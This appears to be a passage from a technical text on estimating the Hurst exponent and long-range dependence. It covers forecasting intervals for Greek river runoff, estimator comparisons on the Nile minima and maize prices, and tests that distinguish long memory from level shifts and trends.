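Hydrologists in Athens, led by Koutsoyiannis, used these formulas to make forecasts. Much of their work concerns the Boeoticos Kephisos, a river that helps supply the city with water. Koutsoyiannis's *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty* describes a drought there from 1988 to 1994, when the average flow was 44% of the average since measurements began. By a rough calculation from the gap formula, the probability of a seven-year shortfall this large after an 80-year record is below 0.1% if annual flows are independent, but about 1–2% if H = 0.79. That estimate of H comes from a record that includes the drought, so the comparison somewhat favours long memory.

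Koutsoyiannis, Efstratiadis and Georgakakos, in *Uncertainty assessment of future hydroclimatic predictions* (2007), used 96 years of data from this basin (1908 to 2003). They estimated H at 0.79 for runoff (the river's flow expressed as a depth of water over the basin), 0.64 for rainfall and 0.72 for temperature. The temperature station had only about 30 years of measurements, so they reconstructed the rest from the Athens record.

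They also calculated how often the driest and wettest one- to ten-year averages in the runoff record should occur. In a record of about a hundred years, the most extreme average should be roughly a once-in-a-century event. The estimates stayed near 100 years for every averaging length under long memory, but under independence some of the longer averages became once-in-100,000-year events.

Their forecasts were for 30-year averages, the usual definition of climate. They first calculated the limits that should contain 95% of these averages. Because the limits depend on estimated parameters, they then simulated a 95% confidence interval for each limit and used the outermost values as the final band. For runoff in the distant future, the width of this band was about 50% of the mean under independence and 200% under long memory. If the estimated parameters were exact, the widths would be about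 32% and 85%. More than half of the width under long memory therefore comes from not knowing the mean, the standard deviation and H.

A band this wide rules out very little, since runoff cannot fall below zero. The band for a single year was not much wider, at 268% of the mean. The forecasts up to 2049 were also conditioned on recent observations, and their bands for the three variables were 2.3 to 3 times as wide as the classical ones. These bands are not prediction intervals in the strict sense, because they combine two confidence levels and have no single nominal coverage.

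### Averaging over the Hurst exponent

In *A Bayesian statistical model for deriving the predictive distribution of hydroclimatic variables*, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2013) replaced the two confidence levels with one probability. Their Bayesian method treats the mean, the variance and H as uncertain and averages the forecast over all their plausible values.

The calculation starts from a prior distribution that favours no particular mean or H, and uses the record to find how plausible each combination of the three parameters is. A computer then draws many combinations in proportion to their plausibility. For each one, it simulates the next 90 years given the parameters and the observed past, and computes the 30-year averages. The middle 95% of all the simulated averages is the prediction interval. For runoff and rainfall, the calculation cuts off the normal distribution at zero.

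Averaging over H widens the interval because the three uncertainties all increase with H. When H is high, the 30-year average varies more, the true standard deviation is probably larger than the estimate from the record, and the mean is less certain. For the Greek temperature record, the standard deviation of the estimated mean was 0.29°C under long memory and 0.10°C under an AR(1) model.

Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis applied the method to the same river basin and to long temperature records from Berlin and Vienna. The table gives the median estimate of H with its 95% range, and the width of the 95% interval for a 30-year average far in the future.

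| Record | Years | H | Width, long memory | Width, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runoff, Boeoticos Kephisos | 1908–2003 | 0.74 (0.62–0.88) | 150 mm | 50 mm |
| Rainfall, Aliartos | 1908–2003 | 0.62 (0.51–0.75) | 220 mm | 75 mm |
| Temperature, Aliartos | 1898–2003 | 0.74 (0.61–0.88) | 1.6°C | 0.5°C |
| Temperature, Berlin | 1756–2009 | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) | 1.9°C | 0.6°C |
| Temperature, Vienna | 1775–2009 | 0.71 (0.64–0.79) | 1.4°C | 0.6°C |

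The long-memory intervals are between 2.3 and 3.2 times as wide as the independent ones. The runoff interval is about 76% of the mean, compared with 200% in the earlier work, mainly because the earlier work applied one 95% limit on top of another. For temperature at Aliartos, fixing all three parameters at their median estimates would give a width of about 1.2°C, so uncertainty about the parameters adds roughly a third to the width. For Berlin, which has more than twice as many years of data, it adds about a fifth.

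They also fitted the model to the Berlin and Vienna data up to 1919 and compared its forecasts with the following 90 years. For Vienna, the long-memory intervals captured the later averages better than intervals that assumed an AR(1) process or independence, but they missed the warming of the last decades. When they refitted the model to the full record, the recent temperatures no longer looked extraordinary. This is only weak reassurance, because including the later years raised the maximum likelihood estimate of H for Vienna from 0.59 to 0.70, probably in part because of the warming itself. Ninety years also contain only three non-overlapping 30-year averages.

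### Known causes of change

All of these forecasts assume that the series is stationary, so that the future will vary around the same mean as the past. But people are changing the climate through known physical causes. If greenhouse gases raise the mean temperature, an interval centred on the past mean will be too low, and widening it is a poor way to allow for a change whose direction is known. "Stationarity Is Dead" (Milly et al., *Science*, 2008) makes this objection to stationary models.

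Koutsoyiannis replied that change over time does not make a process non-stationary. In a non-stationary model, the mean or some other property is a known function of time. He argued that forecasting with such a model requires a causal explanation, a quantitative model of the change and good reason to expect the model to hold in the future. A new dam upstream meets these conditions, unlike a trend line fitted to past data. In *Untenable nonstationarity*, Serinaldi (2018) similarly criticises hydrologists for misusing significance tests for trends.

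Treating a random swing as a known trend makes the prediction interval much too narrow. Koutsoyiannis illustrated this with an artificial series whose mean jumps to a new random level about every 50 steps. If an analyst treats the past levels as a known function of time, the unexplained variance is 0.04. But nobody can know the future levels, and including them raises the variance to 0.38, almost ten times as much.

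This is a strong argument against extrapolating trends found only in the data, but a much weaker one against human-caused warming, which has a physical explanation that does not depend on fitting a line to the record. Koutsoyiannis rejected using climate models because he thought they could not make credible predictions, even for temperature or on a global scale. In earlier work, he, Efstratiadis and Georgakakos were more cautious. They acknowledged that past data may not represent the future if human-caused changes are large compared with natural variability, and that the uncertainty would then be even greater than their bands implied.

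In that work, Koutsoyiannis and colleagues also compared their bands with six projections from three climate models. Every temperature projection eventually left the stationary band, while the rainfall and runoff projections stayed well inside theirs. The objection is therefore serious for temperature, where the forecast needs a changing mean. It matters less for rainfall and runoff in this basin, where the projected changes were small compared with the natural variability that long memory implies. The models' rainfall and temperature generally varied less from year to year than the historical record, so the models' close agreement on future runoff is not a good measure of its uncertainty.

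Koutsoyiannis and colleagues suggested combining the approaches by taking the change in the mean from climate models and the variability around it from the historical record. Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis described the stationary forecast as a necessary step towards a model that includes known causes. Modelling the variability around a changing mean would still require an estimate of H, which depends on how much of the past change the forecaster attributes to the known causes.

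## Estimating the Hurst exponent

A forecaster has to estimate H from the record, and small errors matter. An error of δ makes the interval for an h-step total too wide or too narrow by a factor of h^δ. The main estimators use different timescales of the record, so they differ in how noisy they are and in what can bias them.

### Ranges and block averages

The oldest estimator uses the rescaled range, R/S. One divides the record into blocks of n values, averages R/S over the blocks, and repeats this for several values of n. In long blocks R/S grows like n^H, so

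log(R/S) ≈ a + H log n

and the slope of a line fitted to these points estimates H. Hurst had fixed the constant a in advance. According to Graves and colleagues, Mandelbrot introduced the modern version, in which the regression estimates it.

The method assumes that the blocks are long enough for the power law to hold. Anis and Lloyd's 1976 formula gives an average R/S for independent normal values of 3.02 at n = 10 and 11.45 at n = 100, so the slope between them is 0.58 instead of 0.5. When H is high, the bias is downward because the standard deviation S is much too small in short blocks, which raises R/S there and flattens the line. With H = 0.9, this lowers the slope between the same two block lengths by about 0.1.

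Short-range dependence also raises R/S. In 1991 the economist Andrew Lo proposed a test that corrects for it by replacing S² with

S(q)² = S² [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/(q + 1)) r(k) ], with the sum over k = 1, …, q

where r(k) is the sample autocorrelation at lag k. The test statistic for a record of N values is V = R/(S(q)√N). If the series has only short-range dependence and q is large enough to capture it, V averages about 1.25 in long records and lies between 0.81 and 1.86 about 95% of the time. Without the correction, V would average 2.17 for an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, and the test would usually find long memory where there is none.

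Choosing q is difficult. For fractional Gaussian noise, the expression in square brackets equals (q + 1)^(2H − 1) if the autocorrelations are exact. With H = 0.8 and q = 20, the correction therefore divides V by 2.5, removing much of the evidence for long memory along with the short-range dependence. Lo found no long memory in US stock returns with this test, but a failure to reject at a large q is weak evidence against long memory. The test also does not estimate H.

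A second estimator uses the variance of block averages, as Langbein did with Hurst's data. Under fractional Gaussian noise the average of n values has variance σ²n^(2H − 2), so one regresses the logarithm of the variance on log n and calculates H as 1 plus half the slope. This assumes that the variance of the averages around the true mean is known. In practice the analyst measures it around the mean of the whole record, and the average squared departure is then

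σ² [ n^(2H − 2) − N^(2H − 2) ]

Measuring the variance of block means around the record's own mean, instead of the true mean, makes it too small. The shortfall is a larger share of the variance for long blocks, so the estimate of H is too low. For a record as long as the Nile minima, with a true H of 0.84, comparing blocks of 10 and 100 years would give an estimate of about 0.73.

Detrended fluctuation analysis, or DFA, dates from 1994. It takes the running total of the series' departures from its mean, divides it into blocks of n steps, and fits a straight line to the total in each block. F(n), the square root of the average squared distance from these lines over all blocks, grows like n^H, so the slope of log F(n) against log n estimates H. Subtracting the lines removes the series' mean within each block, which makes the method less sensitive to slow changes in the level. A linear trend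 in the series becomes a quadratic curve in the running total, so removing it requires fitting quadratics instead of straight lines.

DFA is also biased in short blocks. For independent values with variance σ², F(n)² averages σ²(n² − 4)/(15n). The slope should be 0.5, but it is 0.60 between blocks of 4 and 16 values and 0.51 between blocks of 10 and 100. Leaving out the shortest blocks therefore removes most of the bias.

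### Low frequencies

One can also estimate d from the slow swings alone, using the periodogram. This splits the variation in a record of n values among cycles of different lengths. The frequency λ(j) = 2πj/n belongs to a cycle that repeats j times in the record and so lasts n/j steps. The height of the periodogram there is

I(λ(j)) = (1/2πn) | Σ x(t) e^(−iλ(j)t) |², with the sum over t = 1, …, n

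Under long memory, slow cycles account for a large share of the variance, and near frequency zero the expected height is proportional to λ^(−2d). In 1983 John Geweke and Susan Porter-Hudak took logarithms and fitted a line to the m lowest frequencies:

log I(λ(j)) ≈ c − 2d log λ(j), for j = 1, …, m

Dividing the slope by −2 gives d, and H = d + 0.5. Economists call this method log-periodogram regression, or GPH. The method assumes that the power law holds at all m frequencies, and short-run correlation biases the estimate if the power law does not.

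The points scatter around the line with a variance of about π²/6, whatever the series. The squared deviations of the regressor, 2 log λ(j), from its mean sum to about 4m, so the variance of the estimate is π²/(24m) and its standard error is 0.64/√m.

The local Whittle estimator uses the same frequencies more efficiently. It chooses the d that minimises

log [ (1/m) Σ λ(j)^(2d) I(λ(j)) ] − (2d/m) Σ log λ(j)

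Multiplying the periodogram by λ^(2d) makes it level, apart from noise, if d is right. A larger d makes all these products smaller, and the second term offsets this. Robinson (1995) proved that the estimator is approximately normal in large samples, even if the data are not. Its standard error is 0.5/√m, so it needs about 39% fewer frequencies than log-periodogram regression for the same precision. Both methods have the same bias from short-run correlation.

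These standard errors are somewhat too small in short records. Blevins (2025), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration*, ran 10,000 simulations of ARFIMA series with 500 values and m = 56. The local Whittle estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.078, while the formula gives 0.067.

### From standard errors to interval width

With 256 observations, a common cautious choice is to use m = √256 = 16 frequencies. The local Whittle estimate of H then has a standard error of 0.5/√16 = 0.125. At a horizon of 100 steps, an error of this size multiplies or divides the interval's width by 100^0.125, or about 1.8. If the estimate is one standard error too low and everything else is right, a nominal 95% interval contains the total only 73% of the time. The 95% confidence limits for H correspond to widths about one third and three times as large as the estimated width.

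The next table shows how this depends on m. The last two columns give the factor by which an error of one standard error changes the width at h = 100.

| m, for n = 256 | Shortest cycle used | Standard error, local Whittle | Standard error, GPH | Width factor, local Whittle | Width factor, GPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (n^0.5) | 16 steps | 0.125 | 0.160 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 36 (n^0.65) | 7 steps | 0.083 | 0.107 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
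| 84 (n^0.8) | 3 steps | 0.055 | 0.070 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A larger m gives a less noisy estimate, but it brings in shorter cycles, where short-run dynamics also shape the periodogram. An AR(1) with a positive coefficient has no long memory, but its periodogram slopes downwards over these cycles, which biases the estimated Hurst exponent upwards.

In Blevins's simulations with 500 values and m = 56 frequencies, adding an AR(1) component raised the local Whittle estimate by about 0.09 when φ = 0.5 and by 0.41 when φ = 0.8. So a series with φ = 0.8 and no long memory would appear to have H = 0.91 instead of 0.5. Its prediction interval for a hundred-step total should be about 2.9 times as wide as under independence, but the h^H rule with H = 0.91 makes it 6.5 times as wide. By a rough calculation, using only 22 frequencies would reduce the bias to about 0.15 but raise the standard error from 0.067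 to 0.107.

In theory, the number of frequencies m that minimizes the estimate's mean squared error grows like n^0.8. Blevins notes that many researchers use fewer, because an estimate with m this large is sensitive to short-run dynamics. A simple check is to plot the estimate against m. If the estimate keeps rising as m grows, short-run correlation is probably contaminating it.

*LongMemory.jl* (Vera-Valdés, 2024), a paper on a software package for long-memory models, also includes a version of log-periodogram regression that reduces the bias by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. Adding one term for the curve makes the variance 2.25 times as large.

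### Full maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood uses all timescales at once. Given a complete model, such as fractional Gaussian noise or ARFIMA, each candidate H implies a forecast η(t) of every observation from the earlier ones, and a variance v(t) for the forecast error. For normal data, the estimate is the H that minimises

Σ { log v(t) + [x(t) − η(t)]² / v(t) }

The first term of the Gaussian log-likelihood penalises wide forecast distributions, and the second penalises large errors in those forecasts. Whittle's approximation instead compares the periodogram with the model's spectrum at all frequencies, which is much faster to compute.

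This is the most precise method if the model is right. For an ARFIMA(0, d, 0) series, the standard error is about 0.78/√n, or 0.049 with 256 values. In *whittlehurst*, Csanády, Nagy and Lukács (2025) tested estimators on simulated fractional Brownian motion with H drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the estimators' root mean squared errors and how much errors of that size would change the interval width at h = 100.

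| Estimator | Error, n = 256 | Width factor at h = 100 | Error, n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R/S | 0.139 | 1.9 | 0.070 |
| DFA | 0.096 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
| Whittle, all frequencies | 0.039 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.036 | 1.2 | 0.003 |

*Preliminaries on the Accurate Estimation of the Hurst Exponent Using Time Series* (2021) recommends at least 1,024 observations for the Whittle estimator, more than most annual records contain. It reports no adequate length for R/S, even with more than 65,000 observations. The error of R/S only halved with 128 times as much data, because most of that error was bias.

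The data in these comparisons were simulated from the same model that was fitted by maximum likelihood. With real data, maximum likelihood can be badly wrong if the model omits short-run dynamics, as fractional Gaussian noise does. It also selects parameters that give accurate one-step forecasts, which depend mostly on short lags, while the interval for a long total depends on long lags. An ARFIMA model with autoregressive terms reduces this problem, but the estimate of d becomes less certain because these terms can account for some of the same correlation.

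Outliers can also distort estimates of H. In *LEAF*, Lakmini and Vidakovic (2026) compared maximum likelihood with wavelet methods, which estimate H from how the variance of fluctuations changes each time the timescale doubles. Maximum likelihood was 2.6 to 5.1 times more accurate on clean data, but its accuracy fell sharply when they added outliers of ten standard deviations to up to 1% of the observations. With outliers in 1% of the data and H = 0.5, their robust wavelet method had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.139 for a similar method that averages squared fluctuations.

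### Estimates for the Nile minima

The table shows how much the choice of method affects the estimate of H for a real record, the Nile minima. *An approximate fractional Gaussian noise model with O(n) computational cost* (2017) gives the estimate for fractional Gaussian noise, and *Bayesian Consistency for Long Memory Processes* (2024) gives the Bayesian one. The estimates from block averages and log-periodogram regression are from the package's online documentation, and the rest are from Vera-Valdés's paper. The last column uses the h^H rule to give the interval width for a hundred-year total as a multiple of the one-year width. Under independence, this multiple would be 10.

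| Method | d | H | Standard error | Relative width, h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of block averages | 0.156 | 0.66 | – | 21 |
| R/S | 0.425 | 0.93 | – | 71 |
| Log-periodogram regression | 0.374 | 0.87 | 0.048 | 56 |
| Same, bias-reduced | 0.397 | 0.90 | 0.071 | 62 |
| Local Whittle | 0.376 | 0.88 | 0.037 | 57 |
| Exact local Whittle | 0.409 | 0.91 | 0.037 | 66 |
| Maximum likelihood, ARFIMA(0, d, 0) | 0.393 | 0.89 | – | 61 |
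| Maximum likelihood, fractional Gaussian noise | 0.331 | 0.83 | – | 46 |
| Bayesian, semiparametric | 0.351 | 0.85 | – | 50 |

The estimates of H range from 0.83 to 0.93, except for the one from block averages, which may be lower partly because that method is biased downward. Across this range, the widest prediction interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the narrowest. The earlier Nile example used 0.84, which is near the bottom of the range, so its interval may be somewhat too narrow.

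The two maximum likelihood estimates differ partly because they use different models. A correlation of 0.58 between neighbouring years corresponds to H = 0.83 under fractional Gaussian noise but 0.87 under ARFIMA(0, d, 0). The two models could therefore have the same short-run correlation and still give different prediction intervals for a century.

The standard errors for the frequency methods are small because the methods use 181 frequencies, which include cycles shorter than four years. With 26 frequencies, roughly the square root of the record length, the standard error of local Whittle would be 0.098. Using more frequencies is easier to justify here than for most series, because *Efficient Bayesian inference for long memory processes* (2014) found "pure" long memory in the minima, with no need for short-run terms.

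The estimates are sensitive to errors in the record and to trends. *Central limit theorem for the robust log-regression wavelet estimation* (2010) added artificial outliers to the minima. A standard wavelet method then gave d = 0.12, while two robust methods gave about 0.40 and 0.39. Isolated errors add variation mostly at short timescales, which hides the slow swings. *Gaussian linear model selection in a dependent context* (2020) reports that H can be 0.59 or 0.79 after an estimated trend is removed, depending on the trend.

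### Levels and increments

A common mistake is to estimate H from the running total of a series, such as log output, when R/S, block averages and DFA require the increments, such as annual growth. If the levels follow a random walk, the range R of their running total grows like n^1.5 and S grows like n^0.5, so R/S grows like n. The estimate of H is then close to 1, although the increments are independent and the correct value is 0.5. At h = 100, the resulting interval is ten times too wide. DFA applied to the same levels gives a slope of 1.5.

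The name of a series is not enough to tell whether it is the right input. The Nile minima are water levels, but they vary around a mean like annual flows, so they are the right input, as are one-step forecast errors.

Differencing a series lowers d by one, so if d was estimated from the levels, the Hurst exponent of the increments is H = d − 0.5, not d + 0.5. Blevins reports estimates of d between 0.97 and 0.99 for the logarithm of the S&P 500 index from 1962 to 1995. These imply an H of about 0.48 for daily returns, close to the 0.5 expected under independence. Adding 0.5 instead would give an H of nearly 1.5, which is impossible.

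Even with the right conversion, some estimators fail on levels. Standard local Whittle estimates of d concentrate at 1 when the true value is higher. For the logarithm of US industrial production from 1957 to 1997, Blevins gets a d of 1.00 from standard local Whittle, which would mean that growth has no long memory. Three methods that can handle higher values give 1.31 to 1.36, so H for growth is at least 0.81, and the interval for growth over a hundred months is about four times as wide as it would be without long memory. Some of this apparent long memory may be business-cycle correlation, because the estimates use cycles as short as five months. Exact local Whittle, which differences the data fractionally before computing the periodogram, gives a d of 0.10 for the same series. It assumes that the mean is zero, and subtracting the sample mean first raises the estimate to 1.08.

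Overlapping observations also inflate estimates of H. Csanády and colleagues give the example of volatility measured over overlapping windows, where neighbouring values share much of their data. Ten-year forecasts made every year have overlapping errors, which inflate the estimate in the same way.

### Four estimators on maize prices

*Long-Memory Estimation and Fractionally Integrated Modeling of White Maize Prices in Togo* (N'Daam, Katchekpele and Kpanzou, 2026) applies four estimators to the logarithm of monthly maize prices in six markets. Each record has 258 monthly observations, close to the 256 in the earlier example. The table gives the estimates of d for the price levels.

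| Market | Log-periodogram | Local Whittle | Exact local Whittle | Wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbongou | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cinkassé | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Kara | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Anié | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Amégran | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Lomé | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

N'Daam and colleagues consider the four methods consistent because every estimate is positive, but the differences matter to a forecaster. The interval for a single future price levels off if d is below 0.5 but keeps widening, roughly in proportion to h^(d − 0.5), if d is above 0.5. For both Anié and Amégran, two of the four estimates are below 0.5 and two are above. The log-periodogram estimate for Anié would make the interval about 50% wider at a hundred months than at ten, while both local Whittle estimates imply that it has nearly stopped widening.

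These differences are no larger than one would expect from 258 observations, and the upward trend in prices may have raised all the estimates. Even though Cinkassé had the highest d by every method, an ordinary seasonal model of monthly price changes fitted its prices better than the fractional model by the paper's criterion. The seasonal model sets d for the price level to 1, so it implies even more persistence in prices than the fractional one.

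### Memory and roughness

H can also describe how rough a path is over very short intervals. If the average size of a change over a short time Δ is proportional to Δ^H, a higher H means a smoother path. Lakmini and Vidakovic note that in fractional Brownian motion, a single H determines both the roughness of the path and the dependence between its increments. Most other processes have no such link, because roughness is a property of the shortest timescales, while long-range dependence is a property of the longest.

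Stock market volatility is the best-known example. Researchers often model log volatility as a rough path with H near 0.1. If H is read as a measure of memory, this value would mean that changes in volatility tend to reverse, but it does not show that volatility itself has short memory. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (Deep, Appiah and Rachev, 2026) studied 115 large US stocks from 2001 to 2026 and found both rough paths and long memory. Volatility can move erratically from day to day and still stay above average for months, for example if it is the sum of a slow component and a fast, noisy one.

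The width of a prediction interval for total volatility over many days depends on the strength of the long-range dependence. Log-periodogram regression gave an average d of 0.226 across the 115 stocks, so H is about 0.73 and the interval for a hundred-day total is 28 times as wide as for one day. Using the roughness exponent of 0.1 as H in the h^H rule would make it only 1.6 times as wide. Local Whittle estimation gave an average d of 0.440 for the same stocks, which would make the hundred-day interval 2.7 times as wide as the log-periodogram estimate does.

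## Telling long-range dependence from trends and level shifts

An estimate of H can be high even when the series has no long-range dependence. The estimators measure how much slow variation a record contains, and slow variation can also come from water stored upstream, a trend, or occasional jumps in the mean. These causes imply different forecasts, so a forecaster still has to decide what produced the estimate.

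### Shifting means and storage

Klemes proposed two mechanisms for Hurst's finding in 1974, because he did not believe that rivers or climates have infinite memory. In the first, the mean stays constant for a number of years, called an epoch, and then jumps to a new value. Simulated series of this kind reproduced Hurst's finding when Klemes measured departures from the overall mean, but the Hurst exponent returned to 0.5 when he measured them from the mean of each epoch.

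To get this result, Klemes needed the probability of an epoch to be roughly inversely proportional to its length, so that very long epochs were rare but did occur. Two years are correlated only if they fall in the same epoch, so the arithmetic is the same as for Parke's shocks of random duration. If every year has the same chance of ending an epoch, the dependence is short-range. If the chance that an epoch outlasts k years falls like k^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, the series has long-range dependence with H = (3 − a)/2, although no value depends directly on the distant past. A shifting mean can therefore cause long-range dependence, so it is not always an alternative explanation.

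Regimes can also arise without outside disturbance. In *A dynamical systems explanation of the Hurst effect and atmospheric low-frequency variability* (2015), Franzke, Osprey and colleagues found the Hurst effect in Edward Lorenz's simple chaotic model, which moves irregularly between two regimes.

Klemes's second mechanism was a chain of reservoirs, each feeding the next. The outflow of a single reservoir depends on its current level, which makes it roughly an AR(1) series. Its dependence is short-range but can still lead a test to a false finding of long memory. *A functional Breuer-Major theorem under finite variance* (2026) examines versions of Lo's R/S test that choose the number of lags q from the data. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and 1,000 values, the version that uses a local Whittle estimate of d falsely detected long memory 99.7% of the time, because the short-range dependence inflated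 the estimate and the test then corrected for too few lags. Choosing q from a fitted ARFIMA(1, d, 0) model, which has a term for each kind of dependence, worked better.

### A slowly vanishing trend

Bhattacharya, Gupta and Waymire (1983), in *The Hurst effect under trends*, proved that a small trend can produce the Hurst effect in a series with short memory. They added to the series a trend of the form

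f(n) = c(m + n)^β

where n is the time step, c is not zero and m is zero or positive. If β is between −0.5 and 0, the trend fades towards zero and R/S grows with the exponent

H = 1 + β

A trend with β = −0.3 therefore gives H = 0.7. If β is −0.5 or lower, the trend fades too fast to affect H, which is 0.5. If β is positive, the trend grows without limit and H = 1.

Pillai, in *Long Term Trends and Hurst Phenomena*, derives the result by comparing the range due to the trend with the range due to the noise. With m = 0, the running total of the trend's departures from its average over N steps is approximately

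[c/(1 + β)] × [n^(1 + β) − nN^β]

The range due to the trend grows like N^(1 + β), while the range due to the noise grows only like √N, so the trend eventually dominates if β is above −0.5. The standard deviation S approaches that of the noise because the trend fades. R/S therefore also grows like N^(1 + β).

A fading trend can take a long time to dominate the range. With β = −0.3, the trend's range is about 0.19cN^0.7, compared with 1.25√N for independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the trend starts at 3 standard deviations (c = 3), its range overtakes that of the noise after about 56 steps. If it starts at 1 (c = 1), this takes about 14,000 steps. A fading trend is therefore a plausible explanation for a high H in a record of ordinary length only if it was large near the start, in which case it should be visible in a plot. When forecasting, the trend's future values are close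 to zero and the errors around it follow the square-root rule.

### Rare level shifts

Economists met the same problem in series whose mean changes suddenly, for example when a central bank changes its policy. In *Long Memory and Structural Change*, Diebold and Inoue (1999) studied a series made up of a level plus independent noise. At each step, the level shifts with probability p by a random amount with variance w².

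A shift that occurs with j steps left changes the total by j times its size. Adding up the variances over T steps gives approximately

p w² T³/3

For a fixed p, this variance grows like T³, as it does for the total of a random walk. Diebold and Inoue considered shifts that are rarer in longer records. If p is proportional to T^(2d − 2), the variance grows like T^(2d + 1), the same rate as for a series with memory parameter d. The expected number of shifts stays the same as the record lengthens if d = 0.5, and falls if d is lower. Diebold and Inoue used this calculation to show that records with only a few shifts are the ones that look fractional. They did not suppose that real shifts become rarer in longer records.

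Their simulations used fixed probabilities, with shifts and noise of equal variance. They used log-periodogram regression to test each series for d = 0 and for d = 1. The table gives the results for 1,000 steps.

| Probability of a shift | Expected shifts | Rejects d = 0 | Rejects d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 15% | 64% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 95% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.6% | 26% |
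| 0.1 | 100 | 100% | 21% |

The correct value of d is 1 in every row because the shifts are permanent. With one expected shift, however, the tests rejected each value about half the time. They also reject too often in general, since they should reject a true hypothesis only 5% of the time.

A mean that switches back and forth between two values has short-range dependence, but it can also look fractionally integrated. Longer records reduce this error only once they include many switches. When the chance of staying in the current state was 0.999 per step, the test rejected d = 0 in 63% of records of 1,000 steps and 90% of records of 2,500. When the chance was 0.95, the rejection rate fell from 49% at 400 steps to 24% at 2,500.

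Small level shifts can be enough to make a series look long-range dependent. In *Occasional Structural Breaks and Long Memory*, Granger and Hyung (1999) simulated series of 2,000 steps with an expected five shifts each. When the standard deviation of the shifts was about a third of that of the noise, the average estimate of d was 0.35, which corresponds to H = 0.85. The average rose to 0.59 with an expected 20 shifts of that size, and to 0.68 with an expected five shifts whose standard deviation equaled that of the noise.

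Finding level shifts, subtracting them and estimating d again can remove genuine long memory, so it does not settle whether a series has long memory or level shifts. Granger and Hyung simulated long-memory series of 2,000 values with d = 0.4 and no shifts, and a standard procedure found an average of 20 shifts per series. After they subtracted these, the estimate of d fell to −0.45. In series of only 50 values, a common selection criterion found at least one shift 81% of the time when d was 0.4, compared with 9% for independent values.

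They then estimated d for the absolute daily returns of the S&P 500, a measure of volatility, in ten periods from 1928 to 1991. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. After they removed between 5 and 17 estimated shifts from each period, no significant long memory remained. When they used a second method to find the shifts, the estimates of d in several periods were clearly negative, as low as −0.52, which suggests that this method removed too much. Granger and Hyung called the evidence mixed and thought a full analysis should allow for both shifts and long memory.

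### Qu's test

Analysts can use the periodogram to distinguish long memory from level shifts and trends. Under long memory, its height is proportional to λ^(−2d) at all low frequencies, so a plot of its logarithm against log λ has a constant slope of −2d there. In a short-memory series with rare shifts or a smooth trend, the slow variation is confined to roughly the √n lowest frequencies. The slope is about −2 at those frequencies, as if d were 1, and flat at higher ones, as if d were 0. An estimate of d from only a few frequencies is therefore high and falls as more are included, whereas short-run correlation makes the estimate rise as more are included.

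Qu (2010), in *A Test Against Spurious Long Memory*, turned this into a formal test. It starts from the hypothesis of stationary long memory and needs no assumption about the number of shifts or the shape of the trend. One first fits local Whittle to m frequencies, which gives a fitted height F(j) at each frequency, and then computes

W = max | Σ v(j) [I(λ(j))/F(j) − 1] | / √V

The weight v(j) is log λ(j) minus its average over the m frequencies, and V is the sum of all m squared weights. The sum in the numerator runs from the lowest frequency up to a cut-off, and W uses the cut-off, above a chosen minimum, that gives this sum its largest absolute value. The sum over all m frequencies is exactly zero because the estimate of d is chosen to make it so. Under true long memory, the sum also stays close to zero at smaller cut-offs. If the slope changes, the fitted line is too flat at the lowest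 frequencies and too steep at the others, so the deviations accumulate before they cancel. With the minimum cut-off set at 2% of the frequencies, the test rejects long memory at the 5% level when W exceeds 1.25.

Qu recommends using m = n^0.7 frequencies for a series of n values. One of his examples has 1,000 values and five expected shifts as large as the noise, so m is 126. By a rough calculation, the shifts dominate only about the 16 lowest frequencies, whose cycles last 60 steps or more.

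When Qu first filtered out short-run correlation, the test rejected true long memory in simulations at about the intended rate or less often. Without the filter, it did so 35% of the time for a series of 500 values with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8. Qu also compared the test's power with five others', using four kinds of regime change and two kinds of trend. With 3,000 or more values, it was the most powerful in five of the six cases. One of the other tests, which compares estimates of d after averaging the data over longer and longer blocks, detected the false long memory 11% to 46% of the time even with 9,000 values.

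Few annual records are long enough for such a test. With 100 values, m is 25 and the slope should change near the tenth frequency, so the test compares two short, noisy stretches of the periodogram. Failure to reject is then weak evidence for long memory.

Qu rejected stationary long memory for monthly northern hemisphere temperatures from 1854 to 1989 and for US inflation from 1958 to 2008. In both cases the estimate of d was 0.33 with the recommended m but above 0.5 with few frequencies. For the volatility of the yen–dollar exchange rate, the estimate was 0.47 whichever frequencies he used, and W was only 0.41. The test also rejects when a long-memory series contains shifts or a trend, so a rejection does not rule out long memory. After a rejection, the forecaster has to estimate d again, allowing for shifts or a trend.

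The test of Berkes, Horváth and colleagues, in *On Discriminating Between Long-Range Dependence and Changes in Mean*, reverses the hypotheses by taking short memory with one shift in mean as the null. It estimates the date of the shift, splits the record there and checks whether either part still varies too slowly for short memory. According to *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series* (2024), Changryong Baek and Vladas Pipiras found that this test can have low power and proposed a more powerful one based on local Whittle estimation. A short record may not be enough to reject either hypothesis, so an analyst who runs only one kind of test is likely to keep whichever explanation it assumes. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) states that no universal test can tell long memory from an unknown form of non-stationarity.

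### Is the Nile record homogeneous?

The Nile minima look like a long-memory series when the whole record is tested, but parts of the record differ. *Testing for Homogeneity of Variance in Time Series* (Whitcher, Byers and colleagues, 2001) reports that a goodness-of-fit test by Beran gave fractional Gaussian noise a p-value of 0.70 for the whole record. The first hundred years or so are visibly more variable than the rest, and when Beran divided the first 600 years into two parts, the estimates of the memory parameter d were very different.

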